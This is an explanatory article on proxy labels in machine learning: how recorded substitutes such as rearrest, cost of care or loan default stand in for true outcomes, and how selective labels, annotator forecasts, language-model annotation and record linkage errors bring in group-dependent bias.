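# Proxy labels: substitutes for true outcomes in machine learning, and the social bias they carry

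## What is a proxy label, and why is the true outcome missing?

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that a machine-learning model learns to predict because the data do not contain the outcome the model's users care about. For example, a hospital that wants to know which patients are ill might train a model on the cost of their care, and a court that wants to know who will commit another crime might train one on rearrests. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes how the risk scores such models produce help doctors choose treatments, banks grant loans, colleges admit students and judges decide whom to detain before trial.

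Most such models come from supervised learning. A developer collects past cases, each with a set of features X (age, diagnoses, income) and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. An algorithm searches for a rule that turns features into labels with as few errors as possible. For a new person, the rule returns a score, usually an estimated probability, and somebody sets a cut-off above which the person gets the treatment or is refused the loan. Researchers who study discrimination also track each person's group A, such as race or sex, whether or not the model has access to it. The procedure treats the labels as correct without checking them, and developers habitually call them "ground truth".

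Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, distinguish the true outcome (Y*), which the decision-maker wants to know whether or not anyone records it, from the proxy label (Y), which the model predicts in its place. Their four examples pair medical need with the cost of care, reoffending with rearrest, creditworthiness with loan default, and job performance with a supervisor's review. The two parts of each pair are correlated to some degree, which is why people are tempted to substitute one for the other. But a sick person can spend little, an offender can escape arrest, a careful borrower can default after a factory closes, and a good employee can get a poor review from a hostile manager. When errors like these are systematic and fall more heavily on one group than another, the result is label bias. Guerdan and colleagues use a wider term, "target variable bias", for every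 systematic gap between Y* and Y.

In the same literature, "proxy" can also mean a feature that stands in for race or sex, as a postcode can. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) uses the word that way. Such features raise different problems from substitutes for an outcome.

### Why the data lack the true outcome

Often the true outcome cannot be measured directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call such an outcome an unobservable theoretical construct, a term from social science for abstractions such as socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness or risk of recidivism. An analyst has to infer the construct from things that can be observed, using assumptions about how the two relate. This step is called operationalisation.

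Their simplest case is socioeconomic status. An analyst could assume that status equals income, which would rank an artist with a large inheritance and small earnings far too low. Measuring income can introduce a separate error. Human Rights Watch found that Britain's Universal Credit benefit system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month. Someone whose monthly salary of £1,000 arrived on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result.

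Social scientists judge an operationalisation by its reliability and its validity. Reliability is whether the same person gets the same result twice. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Validity is the degree to which the result is right. A label can be highly reliable and still poor. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool for American courts, defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Two clerks who look up the same file will agree on whether it contains an arrest, but the arrest may be false, and the file won't show crimes that never led to an arrest.

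Sometimes the true outcome is missing because people disagree about how to define it. *Artificial or intelligent?*, a paper on selecting medical students, describes what researchers in that field call "the criterion problem", the lack of consensus on what a good doctor is. Studies have tended to use supervisors' ratings instead. Collecting more data would not solve the problem, because someone first has to decide what to measure.

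Other outcomes could be observed but go unreported. A doctor can test for a disease only in patients who come in, and *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* points out that whether they come in depends on their finances and how severe their symptoms are. Sick people who stay home look the same in the hospital's data as people who are well. A group's recording rate is the share of its true cases that appear in the proxy label. If poverty keeps one group away from the clinic, its recording rate falls, and the group seems healthier than it is.

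The true outcome may also take too long to observe. A model of ten-year cardiovascular risk needs data from patients followed for ten years, and treatment may have changed by then. Developers who cannot wait use an outcome that occurs sooner. COMPAS's definition of recidivism makes this compromise with a two-year window, which counts a person who reoffends in the third year as a success.

### Selective labels: the lender's missing borrowers

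Finally, the true outcome can be missing because the decision that a model should improve also determines whose outcomes can be observed. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named such data "selectively labeled" in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant skips the hearing only if a judge released the defendant.

Lending shows the same structure more plainly. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering it as a graduate student while advising a company that made very small loans. Its loan officers approved some applicants and refused others, and the company had repayment data only for those they approved. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people apply, the officers approve 600, and 60 of those default. A developer wants to know whether a model would choose better.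 The model would refuse 100 of the 600, and the company's records show that 30 of these defaulted, so it would certainly avoid those 30 defaults. But it would also approve 100 of the 400 people the officers refused, and the company has no repayment data for them. The model's 600 loans would produce 30 defaults if all 100 repaid and 130 if all 100 defaulted, compared with the officers' 60. The company's data are compatible with both outcomes, so they cannot show whether the model would choose better than the officers.

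D'Amour shows that this range of uncertainty is proportional to the share of applicants whom humans refuse but the model would accept. A lender who wants to use a model to widen access to credit can therefore learn the least from past loans. Lenders also see their losses from bad loans in their accounts, but have no record of the harm to applicants they wrongly refused.

Let D = 1 if the decision made it possible to observe a person's outcome. A developer wants P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given a person's features. According to De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, the algorithm instead estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the probability among people whom a human had already judged a reasonable risk. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded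 label as Y = Z·Y*, where Y* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if the case was open to observation and 0 if not. Unless the analyst keeps track of Z, every refused applicant enters the data as a zero, the same label as someone who did not default.

Statisticians usually correct a lopsided sample by giving extra weight to the approved applicants who most resemble the refused ones. This works only if the officers relied on nothing outside the recorded features and every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. The first condition fails when a loan officer meets applicants in person. De-Arteaga and colleagues concentrate on the second. In New Hampshire, a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, and no weighting scheme can recover the behaviour of people who are never released. They propose using the human decision as the label wherever humans almost always decide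 the same way. On records from the child-maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, this left overall accuracy unchanged, probably because call workers' refusals to investigate were seldom predictable enough to qualify. The proposal also assumes that experts who agree are right, but they may share a prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave that possibility for later work.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency between decision-makers. Their method, "contraction", starts with the people whom the most lenient decision-maker approved and has the model refuse some of them until its approval rate matches that of a stricter colleague. It then compares failures among the people the model approved with failures among those the colleague approved. This avoids guessing at unseen outcomes, but it cannot test a model on anyone whom the most lenient decision-maker turned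 down.

### Five sources of bias in the target

Selective labels are one of five biases that Guerdan and colleagues list. They drew a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, linking a person's features, information that only the human decision-maker has, the decision, the true outcome and the proxy. Which biases can arise depends largely on whether the decision affects the outcome. When a moderator judges whether a comment is toxic, the judgement does not alter the comment, so only measurement error can arise. All five biases can arise when a bank, a court or a hospital makes a decision that affects the outcome.

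- Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between Y and Y*. Rearrest as a measure of reoffending is an example, and so are managers' reviews as a measure of job performance.
- Intervention effects arise because past decisions changed the outcome. A school tutors the pupils it worries about, they pass, and a model trained on the results rates similar pupils as safe. Guerdan and colleagues cite work by Coston and others in which this mistake led models to underestimate risk for the very people whom help would benefit most.
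- Selective labels, in their child-welfare example, mean that a county knows about placement in foster care only for the children whose cases its call workers passed on for investigation.
- Selection bias enters when past decision-makers favoured some groups, so that the labelled cases over-represent them. Models that predict rearrest perform worse on groups to whom judges historically denied bail.
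- Confounding occurs when something absent from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome, such as an alarming detail that a caller mentions to a hotline worker on the phone.

These sources compound one another. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a lending case in which the bank both approves the loan and sets the interest rate. A higher rate makes default more likely, so a bank that charges one group more can cause the difference in default that later seems to justify the higher rate. The researchers also reviewed the benchmark datasets used to test fairness methods and judged that 69% had a biased proxy label and 85% had selection bias. Others might classify the datasets differently, but the researchers found some form of bias in every one.

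The framework also explains why a good test result is weak reassurance. Building a model takes two steps, though developers often notice only one. Somebody first chooses which recorded quantity will represent Y* (the measurement step), and an algorithm then learns to predict that quantity (the prediction step). Testing the model on new cases checks the prediction but not the choice of label. Guerdan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from Chouldechova and others in which you imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry you. Researchers often overlook the difference too. In 66 of 72 experiments on people making decisions with a model's help, they treated the proxy and the true outcome as the same thing.

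### Random error, group error and the measures of fairness

Not every error in a label produces unfairness. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with height. When someone measures a person repeatedly with a ruler, the small random errors fall on both sides of the true height and average out. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, and averaging does not remove the gap. This error is label bias because it differs by group.

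Random error can also do harm, especially in yes-or-no labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites a demonstration by Gruber and others that training on error-prone labels can bias a model systematically even when the individual errors follow no pattern. For example, if a clerk reverses one label in ten at random, a condition that affects 2% of people will appear to affect 11.6%, because most of the mistakes will be healthy people labeled as sick. A model trained on such labels could still rank people in the right order, but its probabilities would be badly wrong.

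Researchers mostly use a few measures to judge whether a model treats groups alike. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) sets them out. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it fails to flag. Calibration across groups, which Ferrara lists under "sufficiency", holds when people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their group. All of these measures require an outcome, and in practice researchers use Y.

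The invented counts below illustrate a possible result. Each group has 1,000 members, of whom 150 are ill. The records include every ill person in Group 1 but only half of those in Group 2. The model flags people for extra care.

| | Group 1, flagged | Group 1, not flagged | Group 2, flagged | Group 2, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 400 | 600 | 100 | 900 |
| Ill according to the records (Y) | 120 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
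| Truly ill (Y*) | 120 | 30 | 60 | 90 |

The model is perfectly calibrated against the records, which show illness in 30% of flagged people and 5% of the rest in both groups. It is badly calibrated against the true outcomes. Among flagged people, 30% of Group 1 and 60% of Group 2 are actually ill, so members of Group 2 have to be much sicker to be flagged. The false negative rate is 20% in Group 1 (30 of 150) and 60% in Group 2 (90 of 150), and the false positive rates are 33% and 5%. The false negative rates calculated from the records are also 20% and 60%, but only because the records miss the same share of Group 2's cases among flagged and unflagged people, which an auditor could not count on.

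Kleinberg and others, and separately Chouldechova, proved that when an outcome is more common in one group than another, no model can be calibrated across groups and also have equal error rates, except in highly restrictive cases. In the table, both groups fall ill at a rate of 15%, but the recorded rates are 15% and 7.5%. An analyst who trusted the records would conclude that a trade-off between calibration and equal error rates was unavoidable, even though the difference in recording had created it.

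### Where substitutes come from

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare for *Measurement as Bricolage*. They found that the data scientists mostly start from whatever data they have and work backwards, whereas textbook measurement starts with a concept and then designs a way to collect data on it. One, who was building a model for university admissions, proposed to predict whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had used that target before. Another, who was working on an online maths tutor, lacked "gold standard" test scores but found a workaround instead of asking for more, because he or she thought extra testing would take time from lessons. Several had firm minimums for predictive accuracy but were far more flexible about whether the target measured what it was supposed to. The paper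 plausibly explains this by the fact that accuracy, unlike validity, comes as a single number. The sample is too small to establish how common these practices are, and it was drawn from the researchers' own professional networks.

A substitute can come from three sources. The first is the organisation's own records, such as bills, repayment histories and staff appraisals. The organisation can also pay annotators (people, or a language model in their place) to judge and label each item, as a radiologist does with a scan. Or it can use third-party data held by a body such as a credit bureau, an insurer, a disease registry or a police force. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, warns that labels of every type can carry bias, including readings from instruments, which may perform differently across groups. An organisation's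 own records cost least, but they contain its past decisions, so a developer who distrusts those decisions has good reason to use annotators or third-party data instead.

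## Why can human annotators often not supply the outcome?

Human annotation works well when the answer is visible in the case. A radiologist who marks a tumour in a scan is reporting something in the image. A colleague can check the mark against the same image, and a biopsy can often settle a dispute. An admissions tutor who labels some old applications "would have done well" can only forecast or guess, because nothing in the file shows how a rejected applicant would have done. The same is true of an annotator who labels whether a defendant will reoffend. These labels are stored in the dataset as observations would be, and a model learns from them in the same way.

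### How well people forecast reoffending

The best-known test of such forecasts came out of the dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants, which gave their sex, age, current charge and number of earlier adult and juvenile offences, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. Participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. A simple formula using two features was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which uses 137. According to *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, several commentators have used the study to argue that such instruments are no more accurate than laypeople.

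The 38% error rate matters more to anyone who needs labels. About 48% of the defendants in that dataset had a new arrest, so a person who answered "no" every time would have been right in 52% of cases.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that even 62% overstated the accuracy of human judgement. Dressel and Farid had told participants after every answer whether it was correct, but judges and parole boards seldom get such feedback. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and randomly withheld the feedback from some of them. On the original data, feedback made little difference (64% with it, 62% without). It mattered far more for violent crime, for which only 11% of defendants were rearrested. Participants predicting violent crime scored 83% with feedback and 60% without. COMPAS scored 89%, as would a rule predicting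 that nobody would be rearrested. The participants had repeatedly been shown the low base rate and still overestimated the risk.

Extra information did not help them much either. For two other groups of offenders, Lin and colleagues added ten more risk factors, including employment and substance use. In one of these groups, the half that participants ranked as riskiest contained 58% of the people who later went back to prison, compared with 50% for a random half. The half that a statistical model ranked as riskiest, using the same information, contained 80% of them.

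The participants were laypeople, and professionals might do better. Both experiments also scored predictions against records of arrest or imprisonment, so a participant who correctly predicted that someone would reoffend was marked wrong if that person wasn't caught.

### Information, skill, agreement, volume and access

A developer can treat an annotator's label as the true outcome only if the annotator has the relevant information, has the skill to interpret it, agrees with other competent annotators, can label all the cases, and has a legal right to see the records.

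Missing information is the hardest of these to remedy, because practice does not help if the file does not contain the answer. Practice can improve skill, and Lin and colleagues' participants became more accurate over 50 rounds when they got feedback. But skill also depends on feedback, which is available only where somebody eventually observes the outcome, so annotators tend to have the least practice with the outcomes that are missing from the data.

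Disagreement is a warning that at least one annotator is wrong, while agreement may reflect only a shared prejudice.

Access restrictions rule out the cheapest annotators for much of this material. A hospital cannot post its patients' charts on Mechanical Turk. It can remove names and other identifying details, but an annotator may need some of them. If the charts are not de-identified, the work falls to people who already have access, and they are usually expensive. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, five breast surgeons with direct access to the hospital's record system extracted data by hand from breast cancer records.

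### What it costs

Suppose a developer has 50,000 records and wants three people to review each one, spending six minutes apiece. The work would take 15,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for seven to eight people, and would cost $2.25 million at an assumed $150 an hour.

The assumed pay is at the high end. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Mercor, which hires specialists to train and grade AI models, advertised hourly rates from $10 for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts and claimed an average of $86 on its website. At $86 an hour, the total cost falls to $1.29 million.

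But six minutes is optimistic for all but short documents. Research assistants in *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* needed 2.5 minutes to read one note and answer one question. Physicians in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* took about ten minutes to answer 19 questions about a patient's heart failure. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy*, on a disease of the oesophagus, puts a clinician's review of one chart at 15 to 20 minutes. The breast surgeons spent about 1,025 hours on 1,336 records, or 46 minutes each. At their pace, three readings of 50,000 records would take 115,000 hours and cost about $17 million at $150 an hour.

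A developer can label fewer cases instead. Under the original assumptions, labelling 1,000 records costs $45,000, which most organisations that would build such a model can afford. This gold sample can then be used to check the labels of the other 49,000. But it is a gold sample only if the annotators can see the true outcome, or something much closer to it than the proxy. Otherwise, the developer has paid for 3,000 forecasts of the outcome.

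### Experts and the patients who never woke

The most careful attempt to have experts supply an unobservable outcome concerns people left in a coma after cardiac arrest. When doctors see no chance of awakening, most families choose to withdraw life support. The patient dies, and nobody can learn whether he or she would have recovered. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refuse, except that a lender can reverse the decision. Much medical research counts these deaths as poor outcomes, so a model trained on them partly learns to predict when doctors give up.

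Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 specialists from several countries to estimate what would have happened to patients who died if their treatment had not been withdrawn or limited. Of 2,391 patients at one American centre, 1,431 had died after withdrawal of life support, or of organ failure or another arrest that may have followed limits on treatment. Groups of three or four experts met by video, saw a structured summary without identifying details and the original brain scans, and could question a presenter who had the full record. Each expert then independently chose one of seven bands for the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive. The work took 1,032 expert-hours over almost 18 months. The researchers did not collect race or ethnicity because the hospital's records of it were unreliable, so they could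 not test whether the estimates were more pessimistic for some racial groups.

Clinicians often use a 1% chance of recovery as the threshold for continuing treatment. In 47.9% of cases, the experts disagreed about whether the patient met it. They all put the patient below it in 36.2% of cases and at or above it in 15.9%.

When the same experts saw 34 of the cases again at least a year later, their answers changed by a median of zero bands, so carelessness does not explain the split. Elmer and colleagues also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome. The typical answer for these patients was the highest band, "more likely than not", and no answer fell below the 25–50% band, which makes blanket pessimism unlikely. The check could not have detected excessive optimism, because all 30 had recovered, and no comparable check exists for the patients who died.

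Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, then examined how such estimates affect a model. Their data covered 2,676 patients, of whom 1,650 had died after withdrawal, and included three expert estimates for each of 1,428 of those deaths. They trained ten models that differed only in how they handled the unknown outcomes. On patients with known outcomes, the models performed almost identically, each with an AUC of about 0.92. This means that if you pick one patient who recovered and one who did not, the model gives the first a higher chance of recovery about 92% of the time. On the patients who had died after withdrawal, the models' predictions differed widely. The table covers six of the ten models.

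| How the model handles patients withdrawn from life support | Share of them given a chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|
| Assumes that none would have recovered | 52.0% |
| Leaves them out, but gives more weight to similar patients who stayed on support | 31.0% |
| Leaves them out | 30.1% |
| Copies the outcome of the most similar patient who stayed on support | 23.4% |
| Uses all three expert estimates | 6.7% |
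| Uses the most optimistic expert estimate | 0.6% |

For 323 of the 1,650 patients (19.6%), at least one model predicted a chance of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%. The models also ranked patients in different orders, so no uniform adjustment would reconcile them. Some of the optimism in the last two rows probably arises because Schoeffer and colleagues converted each band to its upper limit, so that "5 to 10%" became 10%. That rather supports their argument, since a minor decision about labels can move patients across the threshold without the usual accuracy test detecting it. They use the term "label indeterminacy" for cases where developers can fill in a label in several ways and have no principled way to choose among them. They advise developers to predict something that can be known, such as how experts judged similar cases, and to tell users that the model predicts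 this.

A follow-up takes this route part of the way. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, treat the panel's estimates as a record of expert belief and keep them separate from observed outcomes. Their model minimises

L = L_certain + λ · L_align

where L_certain measures its errors on patients with known outcomes, L_align measures its distance from the experts' average estimate for everyone else, and λ sets how much the experts count. With λ at zero, the model's predictions for the uncertain patients were on average 41 percentage points away from the experts'. At the strongest setting the gap shrank to 5 points, and AUC on the known cases hardly moved (0.882 and 0.884).

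But the probabilities for those known cases got much worse. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, rose from 0.116 to 0.407. Answering "50%" for every patient would score 0.25. The model had lowered the predicted chances of nearly every patient, including those who recovered. Fitting the experts was only one cause, because the strongest setting also gave observed poor outcomes 32 times the normal weight. Even so, a hospital that used this method would have to decide how far to trust the panel, because it could not work that out from the data.

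### What language models change

Language models have made annotation much cheaper. In the study of care-home residence, a model classified a note for $0.03, compared with $0.63 to $0.83 for a research assistant, so classifying 50,000 notes with the model would cost about $1,500. The longer records in the oesophagus study cost $0.50 to $0.80 each. People still have to check the output, but that can take much less time than reading everything. With a model's help, two physicians spent about 96 hours on 1,734 breast cancer records, and the computing fees were $260. But a model doesn't always save time. When eight physicians answered the heart failure questionnaire with a model's summary beside the chart, they took 9.5 minutes instead of 10.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

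A language model may be a cheaper annotator than a person, but it cannot add facts missing from the record. Given the chart of a patient who died after withdrawal of life support, it has no more evidence than Elmer and colleagues' panel had. It may forecast better than people do, as statistical models did in the recidivism experiments, but a developer could show this only with observed outcomes.

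Accuracy also depends on the kind of task. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that models match or beat crowdworkers on many fairly objective tasks, such as picking out the names in a text, but are less accurate and more erratic on subjective ones.

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how such errors affect research findings. They used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies, collected 13 million labels, and tested 2,361 hypotheses on them. Even with the strongest models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. The rate ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models classifying political ideology. More capable models made fewer mistakes, so today's models probably do better, but the choice of task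 explained more of the variation than the model's accuracy did. High agreement among human annotators on a task did not mean that a model's labels for it were safe to use.

Labels can add up to the correct total even when many of them are wrong. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label tweets, 43% of which were hate speech according to the reference labels. One model, Zephyr, also labeled 43% as hate speech, but only because it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the harmless ones, and these errors cancelled out. Another, Mistral, labeled 75% as hate speech. A researcher who switched from Zephyr to Mistral halfway through a project would see a large increase in hate speech caused only by the change of model.

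### Whose judgements the models reproduce

If a model replaces a group of annotators, its labels may match some annotators' labels more than others'. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, compared three models with individual human annotators on four datasets about toxic, offensive or impolite text. The models did not consistently agree more with any demographic group. They agreed somewhat more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, and somewhat more with non-white annotators on one of the toxicity datasets. These differences were small, and the amount of human disagreement about an item predicted the models' agreement with an annotator far better than the annotator's sex, race or education did. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representation of particular groups is not a substantial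 concern.

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) looked at items for which a model chose a label that no human annotator had chosen, and compared the model's pattern of uncertainty on these items with each annotator's. All four models they tested were consistently least similar to the same demographic groups. The larger models were also more confident when they chose labels that no annotator had chosen.

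Both findings could be right. Brown and colleagues averaged over all items and sorted people into two groups per trait, such as white and non-white, which can hide poor model performance on a smaller group. Lai and colleagues studied only the items where a model stood alone, and their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It would be unwise to assume that either result holds for a new model and task without testing it.

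A model can also estimate a group's view directly. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the answers with the judgements of at least 50 members of the group. A single model estimate of women's views was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers; the paper reports this comparison only for women. The result is mostly due to the imprecision of small samples. Suppose 60% of a group finds a comment toxic. One member's answer can only be yes or no, so it misses the group's figure by 40 or 60 percentage points, and an average of four answers still typically misses by about 25. A model that matches this average is cheaper than hiring four people, but its estimates are still imprecise. Amin and colleagues expect models to do worse on small groups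 and on combinations of traits, where there is less training data, and would keep human annotators for those cases.

### Where annotation works

The study also illustrates a case where annotators can supply the true outcome. If a website wants to know whether its users find a comment offensive, their judgement is the outcome, and the site can measure it by asking enough users. Their answers would be only a proxy if the site wanted to know whether the comment would lead to violence.

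Annotation also works when the answer is already in the record and annotators only have to find it. Admission notes often say whether a patient came from a care home, and a model identified this accurately in notes from 13 hospitals. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* describes a system that runs on local computers and cites the passage in the notes for every value it extracts, so that a clinician can check it. This suggests testing any labelling project by asking annotators to point to the evidence for each label. They can point to evidence of a tumour or a diagnosis, but they can only give reasons for a prediction about an applicant's future performance.

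Those reasons may still be worth labelling. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) have a language model score applications to a master's programme on hundreds of specific items in the file, such as past coursework, work experience and what the referees wrote. A second model still needs a label to learn how to turn these item scores into an overall prediction, and Isley and colleagues use the scores that admissions officers gave.

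## Why can outside data often not supply it either?

When annotators cannot find an outcome in the developer's own files, another organisation may have recorded it. Credit bureaus collect repayment histories from many lenders, and insurers hold claims for treatment. Governments register deaths and learn from tax returns who is employed. Courts keep records of convictions and of judgments for unpaid debts, and data brokers sell address histories and estimates of income. A lender could ask a bureau how the applicants it declined repaid other loans, and a hospital could ask a death registry which of its discharged patients died. Unlike the annotators' forecasts, the answers would be records of events. But the developer has to get permission, pay for the records and match them to the right people, and they cover only what the supplier chose to record.

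### Permission and price

A project needs a legal basis for joining personal records, and often the consent of the people in them. Lewis, Dale and colleagues (2026), in *Disparities in adolescent mental health-related National Health Service presentations in England*, used a database that joins pupils' school records to their health records. The health service could link only pupils who had used it and had not opted out of sharing data for research. Of all 5.9 million pupils, 4.5% had no linked health record, compared with 15.8% of Black Caribbean pupils. Lewis and colleagues cannot tell how many of these pupils opted out and how many the matching missed. A procedure that rightly respects refusals can still leave the data less complete for some groups than for others.

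The law can also keep a developer from learning who belongs to which group. American lenders are not allowed to collect applicants' race, so *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) had to use a platform's guesses of race, based on names and addresses, to audit its loans.

*Reject inference in application scorecards* (Nguyen, 2016) reports that bureau data on declined applicants is costly, slow to obtain and takes extra work to prepare. Researchers who pay or negotiate for data may still not get all of it. A lending platform gave Coots and colleagues the repayments on 79,251 loans and every feature its model used, but withheld the model's risk scores, so they had to train a substitute model and study that instead.

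### Matching people across files

Once a supplier agrees to share its data, someone has to match its records to the people in the developer's data. People change surnames when they marry, families move, and clerks mistype dates of birth. As a result, the matching can miss records that belong to the same person or join records that belong to different people.

Missed matches do the most damage when the outside file lists only people who experienced a particular event. A living patient correctly has no match in a death registry, but a dead patient whose match was missed has none either, so the developer will count both as alive. *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies* gives the example of researchers who linked prisoners to a register of deaths, where each missed match would cause a dead prisoner to be recorded as alive.

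Suppose that 10% of people die in each of two groups of 1,000, and that matching succeeds for 95% of the first group and 85% of the second. If matching is no harder for the dead than for the living, then

recorded mortality = true mortality × matching rate

which gives 9.5% for the first group and 8.5% for the second. The matching rate has become the recording rate, and a model trained on these labels would learn that the second group is healthier. Even if the second group's true mortality were 11%, its recorded mortality would be 9.35%, still below the first group's. The developer cannot fix this by dropping everyone without a match, because that would remove nearly all the survivors.

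Gaps of this size do occur. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2015) tested the rules that England's health service used to decide whether two hospital records belonged to the same patient. Sex and date of birth had to agree, along with the NHS number or, under certain conditions, the postcode. A child who had moved house and whose NHS number was missing from one record would be counted as two children. The researchers applied the rules to 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care and checked the results against a registry with its own carefully checked identifiers. The rules joined few records wrongly (0.2%) but missed 4.1% of true matches. After adjustment for age, hospital and other factors, the odds of a missed match were 3.6 times as high for Black patients as for white patients,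 and 1.35 times as high for Asian patients. Anyone using these links to label children as "readmitted" or "not readmitted" would miss a larger share of Black children's readmissions than of white children's.

*Ethnic differences in COVID-19 mortality in the second and third waves* linked the 2011 census to the health service's patient registers for 94.6% of people. Compared with the White British group, the odds of a failed link were 4.1 times as high for Chinese people, 4.4 times for people of mixed ethnicity and 5.8 times for the "other" group. If linking failed for 4% of White British records (an assumed figure), it would have failed for about 19% of records in the "other" group.

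Minorities' records are not always harder to link. A 2010 review, *Data Linkage*, found 14 studies that compared linkage rates across ethnic groups. Seven reported lower rates for minorities and five reported no difference. In one Australian study, mothers born in Australia were harder to link because more of them gave birth in private hospitals that did not record full names. The effect of poverty also varies. In *Health and Socioeconomic Factors in School Readiness and Achievement Among Children*, a study of babies born very early, children linked to school records were more likely than unlinked children to come from the poorest tenth of areas.

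Two London studies suggest that matching errors can also be fairly harmless. *Impact of matching error on linked mortality outcome* reports that 93.7% of 265,300 mental health records were successfully matched to hospital and death data. The unmatched patients differed from the rest in several ways, but this had little effect on which characteristics were associated with death. In *Improving our understanding of the social determinants of mental health*, researchers could link only half of another set of mental health records to the census, and rates were lowest among young adults, ethnic minorities and people in deprived areas. Giving extra weight to the kinds of patient who were less likely to match barely changed the mortality estimates. These results are reassuring for a project that leaves unmatched people out, but much less so for a developer working from a death registry, who has to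 count unmatched people as alive.

Even when an outside record is matched to the right person, it can put them in the wrong group. *Misracialization of Indigenous people in population health and mortality studies* reviews research in which records listed American Indians and Alaska Natives as white or gave no race, which made counts of their deaths too low.

### Reject inference, and the people who got credit nowhere

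Even perfect matching finds only people in the outside file. Lenders have worked on this problem for decades because they see repayment only from applicants they approved. They call their attempts to fill in the missing outcomes "reject inference".

To use outside data, the lender sends a credit bureau the details of everyone it declined in some past period. The bureau finds those who borrowed elsewhere and returns their repayment records for the next year or two. The lender labels each of them good or bad, adds them to its own borrowers and trains a new model on both groups. Nguyen notes that this assumes default on one product means the same as default on another, which is doubtful when the terms differ. If a bank declines someone who then borrows elsewhere at twice the interest rate, that loan is harder to repay, and the person may default on it even though they would have repaid the bank.

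The larger difficulty is that the bureau has no record of how some declined applicants repaid. Suppose a lender declined 1,000 people, and the bureau has records of 600 who got credit elsewhere, 90 of whom defaulted. The default rate among the 600 is 15%. For all 1,000, it is between 9%, if the other 400 would all have repaid, and 49%, if none would have. The 15% rate may not apply to those 400 because, as Nguyen points out, people without a record are probably not a random sample of those declined. Other lenders may have refused them too, perhaps out of prejudice or for good reasons that appear in no file. Some will have stopped applying, and some will have borrowed from a lender that does not report to the bureau.

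The lender therefore has to guess which declined applicants would have defaulted. One common method, parcelling, sorts them into bands by their score under the existing model and labels a share of each band as defaulters. The analyst can set that share higher than the default rate among approved applicants with the same scores, but has no data for deciding how much higher. Nguyen compared several such methods on 198,587 applications to a French consumer lender, which had rejected 72% of them, and preferred parcelling and simple reweighting to more elaborate statistical methods. But the lender had no repayment records for the rejected applicants, so Nguyen could not check which method labelled them correctly.

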